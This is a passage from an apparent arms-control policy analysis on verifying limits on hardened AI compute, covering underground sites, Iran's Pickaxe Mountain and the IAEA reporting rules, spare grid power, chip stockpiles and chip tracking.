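Small sites are even harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and considers that too little to be a useful sign of a secret data centre. AI chips look much like other computer hardware, and a state could probably disguise the cooling. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and better methods of training across distant sites may let them work together. At the density assumed above, each site would need a chamber of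 about 2,400 square metres, smaller than Intacture. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory as well as watching for construction. Tracking would also help because satellite pictures can show that a state has dug a chamber but usually not what it will put there.

Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than a mine or a disguised industrial building. Power and cooling would be manageable underwater, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and common faults require a technician to unplug or clean a connection by hand. In a mine, the technician can walk to the rack. An undersea site would also need a heavy power cable, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. A working undersea pod might escape detection, but its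 construction and maintenance probably would not. An ordinary warehouse is easier to disguise than a mine or an undersea site, although it offers no protection from a bomb.

### Iran's tunnels and the rule on when to report them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, has been arguing with Iran for almost two decades about when a state has to report that it is building a nuclear facility. The dispute is over Code 3.1, part of the arrangements between a state and the agency. The original version required the design of a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so a state could build almost the entire plant before telling the agency. The modified version requires the design as soon as the state decides to build or to authorise building, whichever comes first, according to the IAEA's *Implementation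 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

The difference mattered at Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, when construction was well advanced, and the American, British and French leaders made it public a few days later. Iran said that it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007 and so was not late. The agency maintained that a state could not abandon the modified rule on its own.

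Iran agreed to apply the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, which also limited its centrifuges, but stopped applying it on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive inspection agreement that does not apply the rule. The agency's board repeated in a June 2026 resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran is legally required to apply the rule and cannot suspend its inspection agreement unilaterally.

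In 2020 a fire, widely attributed to sabotage, destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. The head of Iran's nuclear programme announced a larger replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", according to Kurdistan24's *CSIS Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Iranian Nuclear Activity*. Outsiders call the place Pickaxe Mountain. According to UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*, the entrances are 6 metres wide and 8 metres high, and experts at the James Martin Center estimated from the spoil heaps and other satellite data that the halls lie 80 to 100 metres down. That would probably make them deeper than Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington non-profit that studies Iran's programme, warned that the site could also have room for a small secret enrichment plant.

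The site's announced purpose, assembling centrifuges, creates a problem for any reporting rule. Assembly does not involve uranium, so Iran could argue that the hall is not a nuclear facility and that even the modified rule does not require it to report the design. If Iran later decided to enrich uranium there, the duty to report would begin with that decision, after years of digging. According to Al Majalla's *Iran’s nuclear fortress in America’s crosshairs*, Iran denies any nuclear activity at the site and has never let the IAEA inspect it.

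Iran kept digging at Pickaxe Mountain despite American and Israeli bombing. The United States struck Fordow and two other sites in June 2025. By September, Iran had closed the security fence around the mountain, reinforced several entrances and sped up the digging, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The tunnels bend sharply behind their entrances, which could stop a missile from flying straight in and would weaken the blast from an explosion outside. In late June 2026, vehicles were still using the roads to the western entrances, even though Iran had signed a memorandum with the United States that required it to keep things as they were, Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* reported. On 21 July, President Trump threatened to strike the site. CSIS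 analysts later found more road activity in 2026 than before, according to CP24 (2026).

Iran International reports that the same analysts doubt the largest American bunker-busting bomb could reach the halls. An attacker could collapse the entrances instead, which would cause delay without destroying the complex. This is a serious concern for a vulnerability agreement, because the threat to bomb a suspicious tunnel weakens as the tunnel gets deeper. A rival that waits for proof of what the tunnel is for may miss its best opportunity to attack.

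Pickaxe Mountain has also taken much longer than the 24 months in the worked example. Construction began in late 2020 and was still under way almost six years later, though that pace is a poor guide to how fast a richer state could dig in an emergency. The Institute for Science and International Security adds that once a tunnel was finished, Iran would have to either move its surviving equipment in, exposing it to attack on the way, or slowly make new equipment while checking it for sabotage. A state moving AI chips out of a watched data centre would also expose them to attack on the way, but a state with a hidden stockpile might avoid both problems.

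Two other Iranian sites raise more doubts about relying on declarations. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's attack, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never visited, and the IAEA said in June 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was, so the declaration is of little use. The other site is a smaller tunnel complex near Natanz, dating from 2007, and Iran has never explained why it was built. The Institute for Science and International Security says the complex seemed dormant for more than a decade before work slowly resumed about five years ago.

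In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said the bombing had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible", while its president offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic deal. That month the head of the IAEA said that pictures showed movement around Pickaxe Mountain but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

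Little had changed by late November. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Western governments said no technical obstacle prevented visits to the bombed sites. A week later, the Institute for Science and International Security claimed to have found another underground site, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. According to Anadolu Agency's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi*, the institute described the pace of construction as unusually fast, and its chronology of the work goes back only to December 2025.

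### A ban, a size limit or a duty to report

A ban on all new chambers would be the easiest rule to check, because any fresh heap of rock would be evidence of a violation. No large country would accept such a ban, since it would have to stop mining and building metros. A narrower ban could cover only chambers with the five features listed earlier, but a state could then dig the hall and leave out the power and cooling until it decided to break out of the agreement.

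Neither version of the ban addresses existing cavities unless it also restricts what their owners may install in them. Without such a restriction, the state with the most old mines and bunkers would start with an advantage. Filling them in would be expensive and would make no sense for a working mine. Limiting their power supply is cheaper. In the worked example, it keeps breakout time well above warning time even when the tunnels and chips are ready.

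A size limit would let small projects go ahead without argument. But if the parties allowed chambers of up to 4,000 square metres, each could hold 10 megawatts at the assumed density, and ten would hold the 100 megawatts that the limit was meant to prevent. The parties could apply the limit to the combined area of all chambers within a certain distance of each other, but that would not cover twenty small sites spread across a country. The limit would also weaken as equipment became denser, since the same floor would hold 28 megawatts if packed as tightly as Natick. Many existing mines would already exceed the limit when it took effect. The parties would have to exempt them by name or make their owners wall off part of the space, though the owners could quickly remove the walls.

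A duty to report is the easiest limit to accept because it forbids nothing, but its value depends almost entirely on timing. Suppose a state has its power and chips ready and only needs to dig and fit out a chamber. If it must report when it decides to dig, its rival gets 34 months' notice. If a version of the 180-day rule instead required a report 180 days before the first chips arrive underground, the notice could be as short as six months plus any remaining installation time. The rival in the example needs nine months to detect, decide and act. A report would remove the need to detect, but if detection takes little of those nine months, six months might not be enough to decide and act.

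It is hard to establish when a government has made a "decision" to build, because governments approve big projects in stages and can say that the final approval has not happened yet. A tunnel's purpose is even harder to establish, as Pickaxe Mountain shows. It would be safer to require a report on any chamber above a certain size and depth, whatever its stated use, before the first digging contract or the first blast, whichever came earlier. If a satellite then found a large unreported chamber, the failure to report would itself be a violation, and the rival would not have to prove what the chamber was for.

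The obvious objection is that the IAEA's board has repeatedly found Iran in violation, and inspectors still cannot get in. No higher authority would enforce a rule between the United States and China either. But under such a rule each side would learn early that the other had stopped cooperating, and early notice is most of what a vulnerability agreement is meant to provide.

A duty to report new construction would not cover existing cavities, so the declared baseline would have to list them, with their locations, dimensions and power supply. Any later change of use or large new power connection would need its own report. The list would have to include sites like the 2007 tunnel complex near Natanz. Both governments would probably agree to list limestone mines, but they would be much less willing to list military command bunkers, some of which already have thick rock overhead and their own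 power supply.

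## Spare power capacity at sites that could be hardened

Even with a finished cavern and a warehouse of chips, a site can't run the chips until it has power, which takes 30 months to bring in in the worked example. That estimate is realistic for much of the United States but probably too long for China. In any country, there is no wait if the site already has a large enough power line.

### Why electricity is slow

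Before connecting a new user that wants more than 100 megawatts, a grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the load, and often has to rewire existing lines or build a substation or a new high-voltage line, according to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, some large users face waits of more than eight years.

Queues for grid connections have grown fast. Requests from large users in Texas rose from 63 to 226 gigawatts during 2025, and data centres account for 77% of the total, according to the law firm Foley. Great Britain's queue grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts, although peak demand there is 45 gigawatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Developers will probably never build much of this capacity. Foley reports that 60% of the power projects that joined the Texas queue by 2020 never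 reached a connection agreement.

The five years often quoted for an American grid connection is the median for power projects that started operating in 2025, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those projects feed the grid, whereas a data centre draws from it. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same queue as a stand-in for data centres and gets 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of 30 months for grid-powered sites may be a better guide, though it leaves out early planning and land permits.

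Even a user at the front of the queue needs transformers, which convert electricity between the high voltages of long-distance lines and the lower voltages that customers can use. In mid-2025, large transformers took an average of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) to arrive, according to Power Magazine. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years. Manufacturers build each large transformer to order, so one meant for another site may not fit.

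Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. The International Energy Agency found that slow connections are pushing many of them towards on-site gas, mostly in the United States (cited in Quartz, 2026). But gas turbines are scarce too. In July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Newkirk and colleagues allow about four years to get a gas plant running, even with the fastest delivery any manufacturer quotes. Piston engines take one to three years to arrive, according to Foley's *The Great Power Up*.

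Solar panels with batteries are the quickest option that Newkirk and colleagues model, at 24 months, but they would be a poor fit for a protected site. Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a 131-megawatt site needs at least 520 megawatts of panels, which would cover about 9 square kilometres of open ground.

Some of these waits make the shortage look worse than it is. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* describes buyers who reserve factory slots long before their projects are approved, and analysts who suspect that others order the same equipment from several suppliers. A government in a hurry could also move its own project to the front of the queue, waive permits and take transformers from someone else. It would still have to build the substation and find transformers that fit,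 so power might take a year instead of two and a half, though this is a guess and there seems to be no better published estimate.

### Why ordinary companies want too much power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years. Apart from demand for computing, the time it takes to get power affected returns more than anything else they tested. In the United States, a one-year delay costs $543 million, or roughly 5.5% of the site's value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. A three-month delay costs $178 million. Delays are expensive because they postpone income, and a site running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month.

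Excess power is therefore weak evidence of hedging. A company that needs 120 megawatts now, expects to grow and would wait years for each enlargement has good reason to ask for 300 at the start. It also has some commercial reason to ask for less, because Osmonbekov reports that utilities are asking developers for more money up front in case a data centre never opens and leaves them with unused equipment. It is harder to explain why an operator would pay for 180 idle megawatts year after year with no prospective customers.

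### Three kinds of spare capacity

"Spare power" can mean three different things:

- A national surplus is generating capacity beyond what the whole country needs. It helps a protected site only after somebody has built a line to it.
- An oversized connection is a line and substation that can carry more than one particular site uses. The site can draw the extra power as soon as it has equipment to run.
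- Backup and mobile generators stand at the site or can arrive by truck. They work without the grid, but they need fuel.

Backup generators can often supply a site's entire load, so in principle they could double its power. But diesel is poorly suited to running a cluster for months. At a typical quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, generating 100 megawatts would burn 600,000 litres a day, or about 20 tanker loads. Gas turbines supplied by pipeline don't need these deliveries. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses roughly 460 megawatts of them, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

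A rival that cannot reach the chips can still cut their power at a site with an oversized grid connection, because the line and usually the substation stand in the open. A state serious about surviving an attack would want generators underground too, and might consider a small reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A reactor in a cavern would be much stronger evidence of a hedge than a large substation outside one.

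### China's surplus and why a national cap would fail

China has far more spare power capacity nationally than the United States. Its reserve margin, the capacity beyond peak demand, has never dropped below 80 to 100%, according to David Fishman, a Shanghai energy consultant cited in Fortune (2025). American regional grids typically have about 15%. The South China Morning Post reports that China added about 445 gigawatts of capacity in the first 11 months of 2025, while the US government projected 64 gigawatts of American additions for the whole year. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what it expects the world's data centres to need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*.

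These figures overstate how much power China can deliver at a given place and time. The country had shortages in 2021 and 2022, even though Fishman's figures imply that it had about twice the capacity it needed. Much of the surplus is wind and solar power far from the big cities. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) finds that the largest data centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions that waste the most wind and solar power. China's latest energy plan treats computing as a way to use this surplus. Ordinary energy policy is therefore already putting data centres and spare power in Inner Mongolia, which also has many coal mines.

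Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centres, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. If he is right, a limit on spare power would restrain China much less than the United States. Suppose China could bring power to a cavern in 6 months, an illustrative figure that may be optimistic for a remote mountain. With tunnels and chips ready, it would break out in 6 + 10 = 16 months, compared with 40 for a state that waits 30 months for power. A limit on tunnels would delay China longer than a limit on spare power, as in the earlier case of fast on-site generators, so the United States would have good reason to insist on a tunnel limit too.

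A cap on China's surplus power capacity would not work. Homes, factories and electric cars depend on the same power stations, and a government that has lived through shortages will not agree to stop building them. The surplus is also too large for a cap to matter. A first 100 megawatts of protected compute needs one four-thousandth of the 400 gigawatts that Goldman Sachs expects, so China could give up 99.9% of the surplus and still have enough for four such sites.

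A state with no surplus power could get it by cutting off other users. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Switching them off would free enough power for about 7.9 million H100s. The state could also delay closing old power stations. IFP, a Washington think tank, counted 35 gigawatts of American coal plants due to retire by the end of 2029.

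However, both governments would need time to connect that power to a site inside a mountain. A cap on the power connected to protected sites, and to sites that a state could protect, would preserve that delay without restricting the rest of the grid.

### Measuring spare power at one site

Suppose a former limestone mine holds ordinary servers and no AI chips. Its owner declares a load of 120 megawatts, and its connection can carry 300. Then

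spare power = connection capacity − declared load = 300 − 120 = 180 megawatts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 180 megawatts would run about 138,000 of them. The total depends heavily on the type of chip. The same power would support about 86,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and about 380,000 with the newer hardware planned for OpenAI's site in Texas.

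The connection-to-load ratio in this example is 300 ÷ 120 = 2.5. A high ratio can draw an inspector's attention to an unusual site, but the amount of spare power matters more. An archive that uses 4 megawatts of a 10-megawatt connection also has a ratio of 2.5, yet its spare power would run fewer than 5,000 H100s. A site that uses 2,000 megawatts of a 2,200-megawatt connection has a ratio of only 1.1 but has 200 megawatts to spare.

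A breakout could use more than the spare power, because the mine's owner could switch off the ordinary servers and give all 300 megawatts to AI chips, enough for about 231,000 H100s. For a site that already has thick rock overhead, a limit should therefore cover total power, except for loads the owner cannot switch off, such as pumps that keep the mine dry.

The limit should also cover power capacity near the site. If a gigawatt substation stands two kilometres from an empty cavern, the cavern officially has no power connection, but a state could probably lay a cable between them within months.

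### What inspectors can check

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Connection contract | Power that the utility has promised, including planned increases | A government can order the utility to supply more |
| Line and transformer ratings | The most that the equipment can carry | Duplicates for breakdowns look like spare capacity |
| Generators, fuel tanks and pipelines | How much power the site can make, and for how long | Mobile generators can arrive after the inspection |
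| Meters | How much power the site uses | An owner can waste power to make the load look larger |

Spare transformer capacity is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the owner of the 120-megawatt site installs two transformers, each able to carry 150 megawatts, so that one can fail without shutting the site down. The site's power contract is for 150 megawatts, which suggests 30 megawatts of spare capacity. But with both transformers running and a large enough power line, the site could draw 300 megawatts, which suggests 180 megawatts of spare capacity. The second transformer is normally a backup, but in a breakout, a state willing to risk an outage could use it to supply another 150 megawatts. The agreement should count what the equipment can carry, because a government can change a contract quickly.

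Meters can overstate spare capacity, because power use varies. Newkirk and colleagues assume that an eight-chip server draws 7.3 kilowatts on average and 8.5 at most. After adding power for cooling in very hot weather and a 5% margin, they get a design load of about 131 megawatts for 100,000 chips. The servers average only 91 megawatts before cooling, so an honest operator could appear to have around a quarter of its connection to spare. The parties would have to define the declared load as a peak and say how to calculate it.

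Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation and misses off-grid generators, and that a steady load of 10 megawatts could just as well come from a paper mill or a chip factory. These are serious objections to using electricity records to find a secret site, but they matter less at a declared site, where inspectors could read a sealed meter and count the generators. Inspectors could also compare the meter reading with what the declared equipment should use, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls power accounting. This check works less well where old and new chips share a building. The heat leaving a site provides another rough check.

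### Does an allowance for growth defeat the limit?

Operators with ordinary businesses will ask for room to grow, but a generous allowance could let a state prepare everything it needs. If connections could exceed declared loads by 150%, the mine with a 300-megawatt connection and a 120-megawatt load would comply. Even a 50% allowance would give it 60 spare megawatts, enough for 46,000 H100s, and two such sites would have more than 100 spare megawatts between them. A percentage allowance also grows with the site. If the mine's load rose from 120 megawatts to 180 and then to 270, its permitted spare power would rise from 60 megawatts to 135.

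But the parties have little reason to set a generous limit, because it would apply only to sites that a state could protect. A company that expects to triple its computing could still have a power connection of any size above ground. The burden would fall mostly on operators that went underground to escape drones, and they would have a fair complaint.

A fixed national limit in megawatts would not grow with total capacity, as a percentage limit would, or let small allowances at many sites add up. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set a similar numerical threshold for radars. If each party were allowed 25 spare megawatts across all its protectable sites, a quarter of the first 100 megawatts, it could run about 19,000 H100s on them. The parties would have to lower the limit as chips became more efficient.

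Mobile turbines are the biggest gap in such a limit. A state with 25 megawatts of spare capacity could bring in another 75 megawatts on trailers, and nobody is going to ban these turbines, because utilities hire them for emergencies. Turbines of that size need a steady gas supply, so the limit could also cover the capacity of gas pipelines to sites that could be hardened. But a state could still burn diesel for a few weeks while it finished a pipeline.

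An operator that outgrew its allowance could apply for more before ordering transformers. At current waiting times, the other side would have about two years to object. It would have much less time if the state already had suitable transformers in storage, so the declared baseline should list large spare transformers as well as those in use.

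## Stockpiled chips

In the worked example, stored chips save time only once the tunnels and power are ready. They then cut breakout time from 19 months to 10, because the state no longer has to wait for deliveries. Boxed chips give off no heat and use no power, so a warehouse of them is harder to spot than a tunnel or a substation.

### Waiting for chips or stripping exposed sites

A state without a stock could avoid the wait by taking chips out of its exposed data centres. The chips could keep working above ground until the cavern was almost ready, so breakout would still take about 10 months, but the state would lose their output during the move. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, needed about three months to get newly delivered hardware into service, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*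 (2026). Dismantling and transport would add to that, so this example assumes that 100,000 H100-equivalents stop working for three months.

That loss would be small for either the United States or China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so those shares imply about 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China. China would lose 5% of its capacity for three months, and the United States less than 1%.

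A ban on stored chips therefore preserves the full 19 months only if the state is unwilling to remove chips from its own sites, and the lost output probably wouldn't stop it. But removing chips is much easier to see, because trucks arrive at buildings that the rival already watches and the power draw falls. A state with a stockpile can fill its cavern while every known site runs as usual. Limits on stockpiles are useful mostly because they force a state to do something visible, so an agreement would also need to require parties to report any large removal of chips from a declared site.

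### Where the chips are

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

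Most of the gap exists because the companies involved don't publish what they buy, so an untraced chip isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI thinks the most important untraced owners are probably "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of working data centres that it advertises to customers. Other owners include national laboratories, firms that want to keep their data in-house, and mostly company-owned projects promoted by governments outside the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

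A chip's location matters more for a vulnerability agreement than its owner, and tracing the owner doesn't reveal the location. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't include the country a chip is in, let alone the building, and its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Chip counts are also open to dispute. The Guardian, citing internal documents, reported in August 2026 that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed, and Microsoft rejected the estimates as inaccurate, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*.

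Some chips are hidden, at least from the American government. Epoch AI estimates, with wide uncertainty, that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total. The 1.12 million above does not include them.

### Idle chips are now ordinary

Large stocks of unused chips already exist for commercial reasons. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The estimate assumes a delay of three to six months between sale and use, rather than counting unused chips directly. It implies that the other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or partly installed. That is 40 to 80 times the 100,000 H100-equivalents that might matter in a breakout.

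Lack of power explains some of this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in (Redmond Magazine, *Generation AI*, 2025). Amazon now takes ownership of server racks before it has anywhere to run them. According to internal emails described in TechSpot's *“Dark GPUs” at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), it expected about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion in each month after that, and is keeping some of them in "intermediary" warehouses. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, August's racks would fill a site of about 114 megawatts. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing the racks, while a spokesperson called the storage "best business practice".

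Not every company will copy Amazon. In *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) argues that the big cloud companies probably don't want to store chips that may become outdated before anyone can switch them on. But Bryant also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American developers will lack about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips sold through 2028. If that forecast is right, either chip sales will be lower than expected or many more chips will be stored unused.

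The same column says the research firm BloombergNEF has suggested that companies remove older chips from existing data centres to make room for newer ones. This would save power, but it would also create a second kind of stock: used chips that still work. A government could acquire these cheaply without ordering any new chips.

Trade rules also create stockpiles. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for China by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's import approvals. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the delay involved about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

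China may also hold stocks of parts. An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that Huawei relied on processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on imported memory until the United States tightened its export controls. It also notes that the US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while private analysts' estimates run as high as about 800,000. The estimates may differ because the government counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, several hundred thousand other chips contained imported parts, some of which probably came from stocks. Outsiders can't work out from chip sales how much imported memory is left.

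### How fast a stock loses value

At the end of 2025, 100,000 H100-equivalents were about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. If that continues, the world total will grow at about the same rate, and the share held by a stock of that size will fall to 0.25% after nine months and 0.06% after 27.

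The 20.2 million figure is a year old. At that growth rate, the total is now around 50 million, and 100,000 is about 0.2% of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, this one supplier ships 100,000 in less than five days.

A state would have to add 150,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 375,000 in the second to keep its stock at a constant share of the world total. Purchases that large are harder to hide than one early delivery.

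However, a stored chip still does as many operations per second as it did when new. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest is now more than ten times bigger, but the old site could still train any model it could train then, and better algorithms let the same hardware produce a more capable one. Rivals can mostly ignore a three-year-old stock if they are worried about falling behind, but not if they are worried about a particular dangerous capability, because the compute needed to reach that capability may be falling.

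Market prices also suggest that chips keep their value longer than their share of the world total implies. Even Nvidia's old A100s still rent for decent prices, and renting a B200 cost $6.01 an hour in October 2026, about 40% more than in January, according to 龙's Chinese-language report *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. At that price, an owner who had enough electricity to run 100,000 B200s but left them in boxes would give up as much as $5.3 billion a year in rent. Amazon gives up much less because it can't run its stored racks. Idle chips are therefore better evidence of hedging when their owner has spare electricity.

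### How many spares an operator needs

Chips fail, and a data centre has to replace them while it waits for new ones. A reasonable allowance is

spares = fleet size × yearly failure rate × resupply time in years.

A fleet of 100,000 chips with a failure rate of 9% a year and a resupply time of six months would need 100,000 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 4,500 spares. With the 40-week wait that some buyers of Nvidia's B300 now face, it would need about 6,900.

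The 9% annual failure rate is an assumption, but older evidence suggests it is plausible. If each of the 419 interruptions in Meta's training run had ruined a different chip, the failure rate would have been 17% a year. That is too high for that run, because many interruptions had other causes or needed only a simple repair. A rate of 9% would mean that about half of them ruined a chip. The run used H100s, a design now several years old, and newer chips could be more or less reliable. The parties should use recent repair records for each type of chip and revise the rate regularly.

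A large fleet needs only a few spares beyond the expected number of failures to cover chance variation. If failures are independent, a fleet that expects 4,500 failures will usually have no more than about 130 above or below that number. A faulty batch could cause far more, but the operator could ask for extra spares if that happened.

Applying the formula to a whole country is much less safe. On these assumptions, spares come to 4.5% of the fleet, so any state with more than 2.2 million chips could claim 100,000 spares. If each H100-equivalent counts as one chip, the American fleet of about 14 million would justify 630,000. Even if all of those spares were really intended to replace failed chips, they would be enough to fill several protected sites. Calculating the allowance for each data centre and making the operator keep the spares in the same exposed building would be safer. Operators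 could also hand over a failed chip for each spare they used, which would stop them from inventing failures.

### A ceiling, sealed storage or missing parts

The simplest limit is a ceiling on chips that a party owns but has not installed. Millions of chips are always on their way to ordinary sites, so a ceiling that covered every uninstalled chip would be either too high to matter or low enough to stop the industry. The parties could exempt spares and any chips due for installation at a named, exposed site within three months. CoreWeave's experience suggests that three months is long enough for a site that already has power. Racks with no installation date, like Amazon's, would count towards the ceiling.

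Unlike a limit in megawatts, a ceiling in H100-equivalents shrinks over time as a share of the world's total compute. The parties might have to raise it for commercial reasons even if they trusted each other no more than at the start.

Owners could put any chips they hold above the ceiling in a declared warehouse, above ground and far from any cavern. Inspectors would seal the crates and install cameras, much as they did with Iran's surplus centrifuges after 2015. An owner could withdraw chips by giving notice and naming the site that would receive them. Because the warehouse would be exposed, a rival could bomb it.

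Sealed storage doesn't stop a state from taking its chips back, but it shortens the time a rival needs to notice. In the earlier case, a prepared state needs 10 months to harden its compute, and its rival needs 12 months, 9 to detect the effort and 3 to respond. If a broken seal or a missing crate alerts the rival on the first day, it can respond within 3 months, which is 7 months before the state finishes. False alarms are the main difficulty, because companies will withdraw chips whenever a new site gets power. Inspectors would have to check that each shipment arrived.

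The parties could also store the chips separately from equipment the chips need to run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AI hardware to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips. For example, a warehouse could hold racks without their network switches, which would be kept under seal in another city.

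Separate storage helps only if the missing part takes a long time to replace. If a state ordered new switches on the day it decided to break out and they arrived in two months, it would have them before the cooling was ready, and the rule would cause no delay. Power supplies and pumps are probably too easy to buy. Memory would be a better choice because few companies make it, but manufacturers attach it permanently beside the processor, so separate storage would work only for chips not yet assembled.

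### Tracking chips from factory to site

All three limits depend on knowing how many chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. They think it is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. For a limit on stocks, the tracking would have to continue until each chip is scrapped, or it would miss used chips.

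With those records, inspectors can check a ceiling by subtraction:

chips in storage = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips installed − chips scrapped.

A 1% error in the count of installed American chips makes the calculated stock wrong by 140,000 chips. The same percentage error for China makes it wrong by only 20,000, so the method works better for China's smaller fleet.

Inspectors can check sealed storage by opening a sample of crates and comparing the chips' serial numbers with the list from chip tracking. If a state had replaced 5% of the crates with dummies, opening 60 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would also need to switch on some of the chips, because a convincing fake costs less than a real one. Parts stored separately, such as switches, would need a second register, which would be harder to keep because more companies make switches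 than advanced AI chips.

Tracking is most important for chips in storage because other methods barely work on them. Satellites find data centres by their cooling equipment, and utilities find them by their electricity use. A warehouse of stored chips needs no such equipment and little electricity. It can also be small, since 100,000 H100s fit in 12,500 eight-chip servers. At one square metre each, without stacking, these would cover less than two football pitches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that monitor what chips are computing, but stored chips aren't computing anything. It also suggests whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage, which would apply to a warehouse too and need less new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the stockpile and how loyal those people are.

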